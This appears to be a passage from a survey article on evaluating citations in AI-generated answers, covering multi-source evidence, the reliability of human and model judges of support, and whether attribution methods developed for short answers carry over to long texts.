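| Single | When did "Wonderwall Music" come out? | One page gives the date |
| Union | Which albums did Harrison release? | Each page names a different album |
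| Intersection | Who belonged to both the Beatles and the Traveling Wilburys? | Each page lists the members of one band |
| Concatenation | Where was the Beatles' lead guitarist born? | One page names the guitarist, and the other gives Harrison's birthplace |

In a union, each page covers part of the answer, while intersections and chains require the reader to combine pages to reach a conclusion. CAQA includes no arithmetic, and Hu and colleagues leave reasoning about numbers, time and space to future work.

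The benchmark's examples come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples. For each question, a program found the triples that establish the answer. To create faulty evidence, it deleted some of the triples, swapped the answer for a different one, or substituted unrelated facts. ChatGPT then turned the triples into short passages. For each of the 161,174 resulting examples, a model has to decide whether the evidence supports the answer, partly supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant.

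The table shows micro-F1 scores, which here are essentially the share of correct labels. The first four models received only instructions, while the last was trained on CAQA examples.

| Evidence | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.545 | 0.593 | 0.953 |
| Union | 0.616 | 0.588 | 0.499 | 0.530 | 0.945 |
| Intersection | 0.514 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.939 |
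| Concatenation | 0.451 | 0.591 | 0.549 | 0.583 | 0.850 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models usually do worse when the evidence is more complex. GPT-4 clearly did, scoring 23 points lower on chains than on single passages, but the large Llama model scored almost the same on single passages, intersections and chains. Giving GPT-4 worked examples raised its score for single passages to 0.745 but lowered its score for intersections to 0.473. All these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may do better.

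The models were especially bad at recognizing partial support. GPT-4 did best with instructions alone, but its F1 score for that label was only 0.456. In one example, a system answers that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the cited text names Ledger as one of the film's stars without mentioning his role. The models often accepted such evidence as full support because it shares many words with the answer. A model that makes this mistake when scoring joint support won't detect that some of the needed evidence is missing.

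Training raised most scores above 0.9, though chains remained the hardest type. But the training and test examples came from the same program. A Vicuna model that scored 0.933 on CAQA scored only 0.38 on 215 ALCE answers that the researchers labelled by hand. Further training on a few of these answers raised its score to 0.52.

### Which source supports which part?

If a sentence combines facts from several sources, placing a citation after each fact can show the reader which source to check for it. Liu and colleagues give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", with one citation after "glass" and another after "plastic". Their measure assigns both citations to the whole sentence, regardless of their position. They also note that the scope of a citation is often unclear, since a citation after two claims could refer to both or only to the last one.

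Models often leave out this information too. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, asked four models questions about videos and required them to cite moments in the picture or the sound. Of the 600 sentences they examined, 89 had more than one citation, and 71 of these had all their citations at the end of the sentence.

| Model | Sentences | With several citations | All citations at the end |
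|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 225 | 58 | 47 (81%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 127 | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 136 | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 112 | 5 | 4 (80%) |

The percentages for the two Qwen models rest on only five sentences each. Grouping the citations may also have hidden less than it seems to about which source supports which fact. When annotators split the 71 sentences into facts, they assigned the complete set of citations to every fact because they judged that each citation applied to the whole sentence. This overlap may be more common with video than with separate web pages, because the picture and the soundtrack often convey the same thing at the same moment.

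Even so, one of Wan and colleagues' examples contains an unnecessary citation. The sentence reports that a video defines repulsive forces as positive on a graph, and it ends with citations to the video's sound and picture. They split the sentence into two facts, one about the forces and one about the existence of a convention. Both citations count for the first fact, but the sound alone is enough for the second, so three of the four fact-citation pairs are useful and precision is 0.75.

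By the same calculation, the precision of the sentence about cycling could depend on where its citations are placed. If each citation directly follows the benefit it supports, a program can split the sentence into two claims and give each one its own page, for a precision of 100%. If both citations are at the end, each claim inherits both pages. Only two of the four pairings are then useful, so precision is 50%, though recall is still 100%. Evaluators who use smaller statements therefore need to know how the citations were placed, or they may give a system a lower score just for putting them at the end of a sentence.

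Sometimes citations belong at the end of the sentence. All three sources for the trilogy's running time support the single number 558, so no other position would be more informative. But the reader can't see the calculation. Writing "178 + 179 + 201 = 558", with a citation after each of the first three numbers, would show which number comes from each page.

### Teaching models to combine sources

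Early systems for choosing citations often judged one passage at a time. Patel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) tested two such checkers in *Towards Improved Multi-Source Attribution for Long-Form Answer Generation*. One, an NLI model, selected exactly the right citations for 65.4% of statements in a set where most needed one source, but for only 20.6% of the statements from Liu and colleagues' study, which often had several sources. Some failures were inevitable, because a checker that reads each passage separately must reject two passages that support a statement only when combined. Joining the passages would solve this, but Patel and colleagues considered it impractical to try every combination (five passages can form 31 different sets).

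They instead trained a model that reads all the passages together. Few suitable training examples existed, so they adapted two collections of questions. The first contained questions that take two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer, and a language model expanded the short answers into longer ones with citations. In the second, each answer had a single source, so a model wrote another passage that also supported the answer and two passages on the same topic that didn't. The training data thus included statements that need two sources together and statements that either of two sources supports on its own.

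One example in the paper shows the weakness of machine-written training data. The question is whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles. The expanded answer dates Stark's French Open title to 1995, but the cited paragraph gives 1994. The answer also states that Leconte won only one title, but the paragraph about him mentions one without ruling out others.

The extra training still helped a small Llama 2 model add citations to finished answers. The model chose exactly the right set of sources for 67.8% of Liu and colleagues' statements, compared with 57.8% without the new data. For statements that mostly needed one source, the share rose only from 84.0% to 85.8%. When the model wrote the answers as well as the citations, citation recall rose from 50.4% to 62.1% on one set of questions, but only from 33.5% to 35.7% on the questions from Liu and colleagues' study.

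Patel and colleagues also assembled a harder test, PolitiCite, from 428 articles in which the fact-checking site PolitiFact examines whether politicians kept their promises. The articles average 553 words and seven cited sources, and 1,997 of the 4,839 annotated claims have more than one citation. Their best model for adding citations to finished text had an F1 score of 11.3%. It received only the top five passages from a search, which left out some of the evidence. Journalists also cite many sources for background rather than proof, so annotators had to separate the sources that supported a claim from those that were only relevant.

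A more recent approach is to choose the sources for each claim before writing the answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, calculate how many choices a system otherwise faces. If an answer has m claims and the system has n documents, each claim can have any non-empty set of documents, so there are

(2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ

possible assignments. For six claims and five documents, this is about 888 million. A system that could cite only one document per claim, as in Attributed QA, would have 5⁶, or 15,625.

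In CAGE, one model reads the question and the documents, then lists claims and the documents that support each one. A second model turns each claim into a sentence and copies its citations from the list. The first model still has to find the right set of documents for each claim, and it failed to preserve the supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases.

Yan and colleagues compared the answers GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in the usual way with those they wrote from CAGE's list. The citation score combines recall and precision. ASQA is a collection of ambiguous factual questions.

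| Questions and writer | Correctness, usual → CAGE | Citation score, usual → CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, GPT-5.5 | 66.2 → 61.4 | 70.7 → 92.3 |
| ASQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 → 65.3 | 73.2 → 94.5 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-5.5 | 46.7 → 32.9 | 49.8 → 89.2 |
| ExpertQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7 → 36.7 | 53.8 → 90.9 |

The citations improved greatly, but the answers became less correct. Yan and colleagues emphasize a combined score, the average of correctness, the citation score and a score for how well a system decides when to decline to answer. It rose in every case, mainly because the citation score gained much more than correctness lost. Correctness may have fallen because the first model left out useful evidence, or because the writing models could no longer add correct facts that no document contained. On ASQA, the share of facts in GPT-5.5's answers that the five documents didn't support fell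 from 38.0% to 7.2%. A user who wants to check everything would welcome that, but one who mainly wants a right answer might not.

These scores don't separate claims that need several documents from claims that need one, so they don't show how much of the improvement is in joint support. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) measures joint support more directly, for summaries of several news articles. Guan's system, CAMS, splits every article into claims and stores an exact quotation for each claim. It then groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing, keeping all their quotations. A language model writes the summary from these groups and marks each sentence with the groups it used.

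Guan tested CAMS on 450 statements for which people had found support in at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of that support, compared with 38% for the strongest alternative, without citing more sources. It also reduced the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4. The grouping works best for articles that report the same fact. A sentence can also draw on several groups, so CAMS can cite one article for each part of it. But every group starts from something an article already states, so a total that no article gives, such as the combined running time of three films, would appear only if the writing model added it up itself.

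### When sources disagree

Similar claims must be grouped carefully because contradictory claims can look alike. Guan gives the example of two reports, one that 30 people were killed and another that 47 were. Software that measures similarity of meaning places these claims close together, so CAMS groups two claims only if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. Without this check, the share of correct pairings within the groups fell from 90% to 71%. CAMS also searches for contradictory claims and passes both sides to the writer instead of choosing one. Guan reports that, in a collection of news articles, this revealed conflicts that other systems resolved without telling the reader.

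Citation recall and precision do little to reward a system for revealing a conflict between sources. If a system finds both reports, writes "30 people were killed", and cites only the first, its recall and precision are both 1, because the cited report fully supports the statement and neither measure accounts for the omitted one.

Citing both reports after the same sentence would lower the score. Few people would agree that, according to the two reports together, 30 people were killed, so recall would probably be 0. Precision would be 1/2 under Liu and colleagues' rule, since one report still supports the statement. Under ALCE's rule, precision would be 0/2 if the NLI model rejected the combined text and 1/2 if it accepted it.

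A system can avoid this by including the disagreement in the statement. If it writes "One report put the number killed at 30 and another at 47", each report supports a part and together they support the whole, so precision is 2/2 under both rules. A program could also split the sentence into two claims with one source each. Reporting both figures scores well and represents the evidence accurately, but it leaves the reader to decide which figure to trust.

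The two reports can differ without conflicting if they are about different places, or if one dates from the day of a disaster and the other from a week later. Guan's system tries to restore missing times and places before it compares claims, which should help it distinguish such reports. If both figures were right when reported, the most useful sentence would give the later figure with its date and mention that the earlier count was lower.

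## How reliably can people and models judge support?

Every attribution score depends on a person or program judging whether a source supports a statement. If these judges make more mistakes on long replies than on short answers, a measure of support that works for Attributed QA may not work for longer texts.

### People applying the "According to" test

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether people could apply the AIS standard consistently. They trained nine full-time annotators, who had no background in linguistics, to rate replies in conversations, summaries of news articles and one-sentence descriptions of tables. Five annotators rated each item, and the majority rating stood. Each annotator first judged whether the text was interpretable without seeing the source. They then judged whether the source supported all of the text.

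The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed about support and how long experienced annotators took to complete the whole task. Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Text | Pairs in agreement | Alpha | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 89% | 0.76 | 73 seconds |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | 194 seconds |
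| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 264 seconds |

Summaries have the lowest alpha, but annotators agreed about them just as often as about conversational answers. Their alpha is lower because of the correction for chance. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Dₒ is 0.11 for both, so the two alphas imply a Dₑ of about 0.46 for answers and 0.35 for summaries. Chance agreement was probably higher for summaries because most of them received the same verdict. Across the three programs tested, annotators found support for 87% to 99% of the interpretable summaries.

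Length may have mattered more at the earlier step, when annotators judged whether a text was interpretable. Alpha for that judgment was 0.91 for conversational answers but only 0.46 for summaries, and the share of pairs in agreement fell from 96% to 80%.

Summaries took more than three times as long to rate as conversational replies, but the study can't show how much of the difference was due to their length. Annotators also had to read a whole news article for each summary. A description of a table is only one sentence long, yet it took 194 seconds to rate, presumably because the annotator had to work through the table. The annotators had also practised more on conversations, and Rashkin and colleagues expect that the time for summaries might have fallen further with experience. An experiment to isolate the effect of length would have to keep the source and the kind of text the same and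 vary only the number of statements.

Agreement among annotators doesn't prove that they were right. Two of the researchers rated 50 conversational answers and 50 summaries, discussing each one until they agreed. The annotators' alpha with these experts was 0.54 for answers and 0.61 for summaries, so agreement here was slightly higher on the longer texts. Most disagreements involved vague wording, which the annotators tended to accept. In one case, the annotators accepted a reply that named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, but the experts rejected it because the source gave the founder's name only as "mayer". The passage also mentions "john mayer items" that the charity sells, so the experts' stricter verdict isn't obviously better.

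### Good rankings from a fallible judge

Bohnet and colleagues checked AutoAIS against the verdicts of human raters on 1,000 questions. They compared the share of answers that AutoAIS accepted from each system with the share that the raters accepted. The correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.45 for the older method of matching answers against an approved list. But when they compared verdicts on individual answers from the same system, the correlation was "much lower and more variable". They advise against relying on any single AutoAIS verdict.

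Both results can be true because errors on individual answers partly cancel out in an average. Let p be the share of a system's answers that have support. Let s be the chance that the judge accepts a supported answer, and f the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. The system's expected score is

ps + (1 − p)f = f + (s − f)p.

If s is 0.8 and f is 0.2, the judge gets one verdict in five wrong. A system with support for 70% of its answers then scores 62%, and one with support for 50% scores 50%, so the better system still ranks higher. The systems also differed widely, with human raters accepting between 26% and 66% of their answers, and even a poor judge can usually rank systems that far apart.

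A metric can rank systems correctly and still misjudge the gaps between them. AutoAIS scored the best system at 66.3% and one that used very little training data at 41.9%, a gap of 24 points. Human raters gave them 65.5% and 48.6%, a gap of 17 points.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error for every system. This assumption fails if a system uses the judge to choose its citations. Bohnet and colleagues let AutoAIS pick the best of 50 passages for each answer, which raised the best system's human rating from 65.5% to 71.4%. But human ratings of the systems that used AutoAIS this way were lower than expected from their AutoAIS scores. The more passages a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that the judge accepts by mistake. If none of the 50 passages supports an answer and the judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance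 that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Bohnet and colleagues therefore used only human ratings to evaluate these systems.

### From short answers to specialist ones

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether a source supports a statement, contradicts it, or doesn't contain enough information. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose the right label for about 85% of 242 examples from Microsoft's Bing. Its F1 score was 87 for supported statements and 90 for insufficient sources, but only 45 for contradictions. In one example, an answer gave the average salary of an Amazon software engineer as $131,930 and the source gave $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the answer because the figures were close, but the human label was "contradictory". Most of these examples resemble short answers, because the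 researchers used only the first sentence of each Bing reply that answered the question.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested the same judges on several collections of human verdicts, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The table shows F1 scores for four of the collections, averaged over the two verdicts, so guessing would give about 50. The first judge is the type of NLI model behind AutoAIS. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. The last column gives the best score among the judges that Li and colleagues trained on examples from these collections.

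| Claims from | NLI model | GPT-4 | Best trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed QA | 85.2 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| Long answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 80.4 | 80.2 | 90.5 |
| Replies from AI search engines | 68.5 | 71.7 | 82.8 |
| Answers to specialists' questions (ExpertQA) | 54.5 | 59.2 | 61.8 |

The NLI model judged short answers well but was barely better than guessing on ExpertQA. This is strong evidence that a judge's accuracy on Attributed QA can't be assumed to hold on other collections. Long answers aren't necessarily the cause, because trained judges did better on LFQA, which also consists of long answers, than on Attributed QA. The judge received one claim at a time in all these collections, so the length of the full answer mattered only indirectly. Li and colleagues point instead to long evidence and specialist subjects as causes.

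About two thirds of 321 wrong verdicts examined from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, involved details that the model had overlooked or misread. For example, it took a statement that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime" to mean that he or she had become a traitor. Telling the model to strictly check every detail mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Including the user's question didn't help either, because the model sometimes rejected a supported claim for failing to answer the question.

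Another 27% of the errors arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model received only an excerpt. Some of the human labels may therefore be impossible to justify from the excerpt, which limits how high any judge can score.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how hard the checking can be. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, Ireland could next appear in 2026 and have not been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Human annotators accepted the claim and GPT-3.5 rejected it. Li and colleagues sided with the model, writing that nobody could reach the human verdict from the excerpt. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the annotators seem to have been right.

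### People against GPT-4o

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o. They used long answers, covering 36 questions, from 45 entries to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly event where research groups test their search systems on the same tasks. For each sentence, the judge read the first passage that sentence cited and chose full, partial or no support.

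On 6,742 sentences that people judged from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each side used each label. People chose "no support" nearly twice as often as GPT-4o, which often chose "partial support" instead. The models that Hu and colleagues tested on evidence from several sources also had trouble with partial support.

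The human judges could see GPT-4o's label for another 4,165 sentences, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. Thakur and colleagues consider this promising, but people may have deferred to the label, so the rise isn't evidence that the model's judgement was any better.

Despite these disagreements, people and GPT-4o ranked the entries similarly. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair, was above 0.79, so they put roughly nine out of ten pairs in the same order. For long answers, as Bohnet and colleagues found for short ones, an automatic judge can therefore be useful for comparing systems even if many of its individual verdicts differ from a person's.

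The human verdicts were not always better. Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed sentences to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o on 51% to 52% of them and with the original human judge on 31% to 37%. This evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges, because it comes from one person who agreed with GPT-4o only about half the time. It does show that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

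People mostly went wrong by reading too quickly. For example, a human judge chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. At other times people seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, or overlooked the end of a sentence. It also chose partial support for passages that only shared the sentence's theme.

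GPT-4o received each sentence without the rest of the answer. Both judges chose full support for "This relationship inspired her song 'Dear John,' reflecting her emotional turmoil." But the sentence alone doesn't identify the relationship, so it would also get full support in an answer about the wrong boyfriend.

### Support or citation quality?

AutoAIS did much worse when Xu and colleagues compared it with the human ratings in CiteEval. The table gives correlations with those ratings on 1,000 responses. LQAC is the measure released with LongCite.

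| Measure | Model used as judge | Single statements | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | NLI model | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval's own measure | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

Besides support, the human ratings reflect redundancy and credibility, which AutoAIS recall ignores. Its correlation with these ratings would be below 1 even if every verdict on support were right, so 0.409 is not the accuracy of AutoAIS in judging support. CiteEval's own measure has a further advantage, because Xu and colleagues fitted part of it to human ratings of 200 other responses.

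The middle row suggests that the judge's ability also matters. LQAC is based on AutoAIS but uses GPT-4o instead of the NLI model, and its correlation for single statements is more than halfway from AutoAIS's to that of CiteEval's measure. The comparison isn't perfect, because LQAC also gives full marks to statements that need no citation.

### Model judges in 2026

Several recent studies report that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a small DeepSeek model on clinical claims and the quotations offered as evidence for them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses the older GPT-4o mini to detect five kinds of citation failure. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compares a model with a legal expert on citations in Chinese research reports. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a system for checking legal answers claim by claim, reports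 much poorer agreement. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement.

| Study | Model and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 0.81 and 0.86 | 0.85 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | 0.79 to 0.88 | At least 0.81 (alpha) |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | 0.82 | Not given |
| *GANDR* | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The items in the first study were short, and a quotation gives the judge little text to search. GANDR's judge had to choose among four verdicts, and it often agreed with the two law-trained annotators that a claim lacked proper support but chose a different label. Of 35 claims it marked as miscited, the annotators gave the same label to only 15. The comparison included only claims on which the two annotators agreed, which were probably the clearer ones, so the judge's agreement with annotators would probably be lower across all claims.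 A designer could reasonably use such a judge to flag claims for review, but not to explain what is wrong with them.

How strict a judge should be is still unsettled. GPT-4o was more generous than people at TREC, but the DeepSeek judge was stricter. Across 70 clinical claims, it disagreed with one annotator six times and with the other eight times, and it gave the lower rating every time. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, judging them overstated or otherwise unsupported, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. The three models in that study agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. This gap may not be due to the annotators' standards, because they rated mostly different claims. But on 49 claims that both rated, they agreed only 88% of the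 time.

A source on the right topic can still mislead a judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, linked to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is clearly relevant, but one word of the claim is wrong. When six models labelled the study's examples, they disagreed most often about whether such a source counted as relevant.

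Judges can also rely too heavily on the information they receive. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether models detect that a newer document has replaced the one cited, a fault that a check for support alone would miss. Four judges received the texts and the publisher's record of replacements. They performed almost perfectly when the record was correct. When the researchers deleted entries from the record, the judges caught far fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without mentioning any conflict. A warning that the record was incomplete or unverified largely corrected this for three of the four, but it also brought back their false alarms.

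*GANDR* lists as unsolved the case of claims that something does not exist. The study's annotators rated only the claims the system had extracted, so they could not notice any it had left out.

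## Has progress on attributing answers carried over to long texts?

Bohnet and colleagues expected progress on short answers to extend to harder tasks, but they tested only short answers. Low scores on long texts would not prove them wrong, because the earlier work could have improved attribution in long texts even if scores remain low. A few experiments offer better evidence. Some run the same system on short and open-ended questions, and others develop a method on short answers and then test it on long ones.

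### The systems of 2022

Attributed QA began with three designs. In retrieve-then-read, the system searches Wikipedia with the question, and a language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages. In post-hoc retrieval, the model first answers from what it learned in training, and the system searches with the question and answer together. In LLM-as-retriever, the model produces both the answer and the URL of a Wikipedia page from memory, and a keyword search picks a paragraph from that page.

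The table shows the best system of each kind on questions that people had typed into Google.

| Design | Raters found the answer attributable | Answer matched the approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-then-read | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Post-hoc retrieval | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| LLM-as-retriever | 46.0% | 50.1% |

The two columns rank the designs in opposite orders, which fits the weak correlation of 0.45 between the two measures across all the systems tested. Some of the mismatch came from faults in the approved list, but better question answering clearly did not guarantee better attribution, even for answers of a few words.

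Variations on the best system show one reason for this. The original system wrote its answer from the top-ranked passage alone and cited that passage. A version that read 50 passages but still cited the top one matched the approved list more often, 53.3% of the time, but its attribution score fell to 51.0% because the answer often came from a passage it didn't cite. When the system cited the highest-ranked passage containing the words of its answer, the score recovered to 63.3%. This fix is harder to apply to a sentence in a long reply.

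Search quality mattered a lot. The best system with a trained neural search program scored 17 points higher than the best one that read passages from a keyword search. But retrieve-then-read systems needed many training questions, which would be expensive to collect for more complex tasks. Bohnet and colleagues therefore saw promise in a post-hoc system that used only 64 example questions and a keyword search, although it scored much lower.

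### The same search engines on short and open questions

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues collected replies to 1,450 queries from four search engines that write their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Annotators judged the replies sentence by sentence. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The first average was 65.0% without YouChat, whose citations fully supported only 11.1% of such sentences.

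Some queries, such as "what is the queen of spain's name", came from the collection that Bohnet and colleagues used and had a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. Others, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?", were essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. The table gives citation recall for both kinds.

| Search engine | Short-answer questions | Essay questions |
|---|---|---|
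| Perplexity | 84.9% | 63.0% |
| NeevaAI | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Bing Chat | 72.1% | 55.6% |
| YouChat | 31.6% | 3.2% |
| Average | 65.9% | 44.3% |

Every engine did worse on the essay questions, by between 16 and 28 points. Average citation precision also fell, from 81.5% to 67.8%. A system that attributes answers to simple questions fairly well can therefore do much worse on open-ended ones. (The average of 65.9% happens to be close to the 65.5% for retrieve-then-read, but one counts sentences and the other counts whole answers.)

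Length doesn't seem to be the main cause. How-to queries such as "age paper using tea" also need long replies, but recall on them was 74.6% for Perplexity and 72.5% for NeevaAI. For Bing Chat it was only 50.7%. Recall on some factual queries was almost as low as on the essay questions. It averaged 47.1% on queries whose answers would fill a table, such as one about Michael Jordan's career high against every NBA team.

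Liu and colleagues think recall depends mainly on whether the search finds pages that directly answer the query. If the search doesn't find such pages, the engine writes sentences that its citations don't support. A single web page may explain how to age paper with tea, but probably few pages argue both sides of inheritance the way a particular essay needs.

An engine can avoid unsupported sentences by copying its sources, but the copied text may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution. The cited pages supported these sentences, but the sentences were largely irrelevant to the question. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision of the four engines, at 89.5%, and the lowest rating for usefulness. Across the engines, precision and usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Four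 engines are too few to establish a general rule, but the example shows that a long reply can get a high attribution score without being a good reply.

### Right answers with missing sources

A wrong answer can lower a citation score even if the system is good at citing, because no source supports the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, distinguish this problem from cases where the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete. In their example, a user asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the date but cites only the second document has answered correctly but has not cited evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

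They tested 18 models, giving each about 20 documents per question. For the questions a model answered correctly, they measured what share of the necessary documents it cited. The model could cite one more document than necessary without affecting the score.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document, answer stated in it | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| One document, answer is yes or no | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
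| Two to four Wikipedia paragraphs | 54.3% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Two news articles | 61.6% | 81.4% | 93.8% |

When one document is enough, even a fairly small model almost always cites the right one. GPT-5.2 did much better than the small model on the other questions, but many of its citations were still incomplete despite an average of 87.0%. It answered roughly 1,660 of the Wikipedia questions correctly, and in 504 of those answers, or about 30%, its citations left out at least one necessary paragraph. It always cited something, but those 504 answers were one citation short on average.

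The models usually cited the document that contained the answer and left out those needed for the earlier steps. For the coup, that would mean citing the report with the date but not the page about Kinshasa. Most models did better when the answer, such as the number of days between two events, appeared in neither document. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that finding the answer word for word in one document biases a model towards citing only that document.

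The answers to the Wikipedia questions averaged just over two words, so incomplete citation is a problem in short answers too. Attributed QA asks for only one pointer to a source, so a model could become almost perfect at it and still leave out sources whenever an answer needed two.

### Does practice on short answers help?

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, trained a small model to pick out the sentences that support an answer. Examples labelled by people are expensive, so their method, SynQA, generates the training examples. It takes connected sentences from Wikipedia and has a large Llama model write a question and answer that require them. Given sentences about Michael Jordan's championships with the Chicago Bulls and the team's home arena, for example, the Llama model might write a question about which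 arena Jordan won them in.

They used about a million such examples to train a Llama model with one billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same model on SQuAD and HotpotQA, two collections of single questions with evidence marked by people. The table shows F1 scores for choosing the right sentences in HotpotQA and in three collections of conversations with follow-up questions.

| Training | HotpotQA | QuAC | OR-QuAC | DoQA |
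|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 8.9 | 36.8 | 38.6 | 15.9 |
| Human-labelled questions, seen once | 84.0 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Human-labelled questions, repeated to about a million examples | 86.1 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 51.1 |
| SynQA | 78.2 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 90.2 |

Training on single questions helped with conversations at first, so some of the skill carried over. But further training on those questions raised the HotpotQA score by two points and lowered the conversation scores by 11 to 18 points. This is some evidence against the 2022 hypothesis, since performance on the harder task fell as performance on the simpler one improved.

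SynQA did much better on conversations, and on these three collections it beat a Llama model 70 times its size that had no training for the task. But SynQA's training examples include conversations, so its success doesn't show that training on single questions is enough for conversations.

These results also don't show whether the gains extend to answers of many sentences. All the tests used question-answering datasets, and Radevski and colleagues leave summaries and other tasks to future work. They also tested whether the attributions helped people check answers against documents. The 12 participants took an average of 149 seconds with SynQA's sentences highlighted and 172 seconds with no highlights. Their accuracy was 86.4% with SynQA's highlights and 84.1% without any. It fell to 77.3% with highlights from the untrained small model, so poor highlights may be worse than none, though 12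 people are too few to be sure.

Buchmann and Gurevych provide a more direct test on long texts. As a language model writes, components called attention heads determine how much each new word draws on each earlier part of the text. Some heads point to the relevant evidence more reliably than others. The researchers used 150 questions with short answers to find the best 16 or 32 heads in each model. They then used the same heads to find two paragraphs as evidence for every sentence in summaries of US government reports.

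The table shows the share of summary sentences that the chosen paragraphs supported, according to an NLI model. Each language model wrote its own summaries, so the comparison is between the columns rather than the rows.

| Model | Citations it wrote itself | Keyword search | All heads, equally weighted | Heads chosen on short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
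| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.6% | 55.0% | 50.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.3% | 48.2% | 31.2% | 60.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is how much it helped to choose the heads on short answers. It ranges from one point for the smaller Llama model to 30 points for the larger Qwen model. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because heads chosen on answers of about five words improved the attribution of whole summaries.

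However, the test covers only part of the problem. The method searches for evidence for one finished sentence at a time, which resembles the task of Bohnet and colleagues except that the answer is longer. It also always returns two paragraphs, whereas a model writing its own citations can give fewer. This may explain part of the gap between the first column and the others. Keyword search did well for the Llama models, possibly because a summary sentence tends to repeat words from the report.

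### Citing while writing or afterwards

If the hypothesis held in a strong form, the best design for short answers would also be the best for long ones. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that write an answer and its citations together with systems that write a draft first and then add citations. Nearly all of them used the same small Llama model. Of the datasets, FEVER consists of single claims, while ALCE and LongBench-Cite require written answers to questions. The metrics include correctness, which combines the precision and recall of the citations, and coverage, which is meant to show how many of the reference citations appear in the output.

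| Collection | Correctness, cited while writing | Correctness, cited afterwards | Coverage, cited while writing | Coverage, cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 94% | 75% | 27% | 74% |
| ALCE | 21% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite | 12% | 12% | 65% | 78% |

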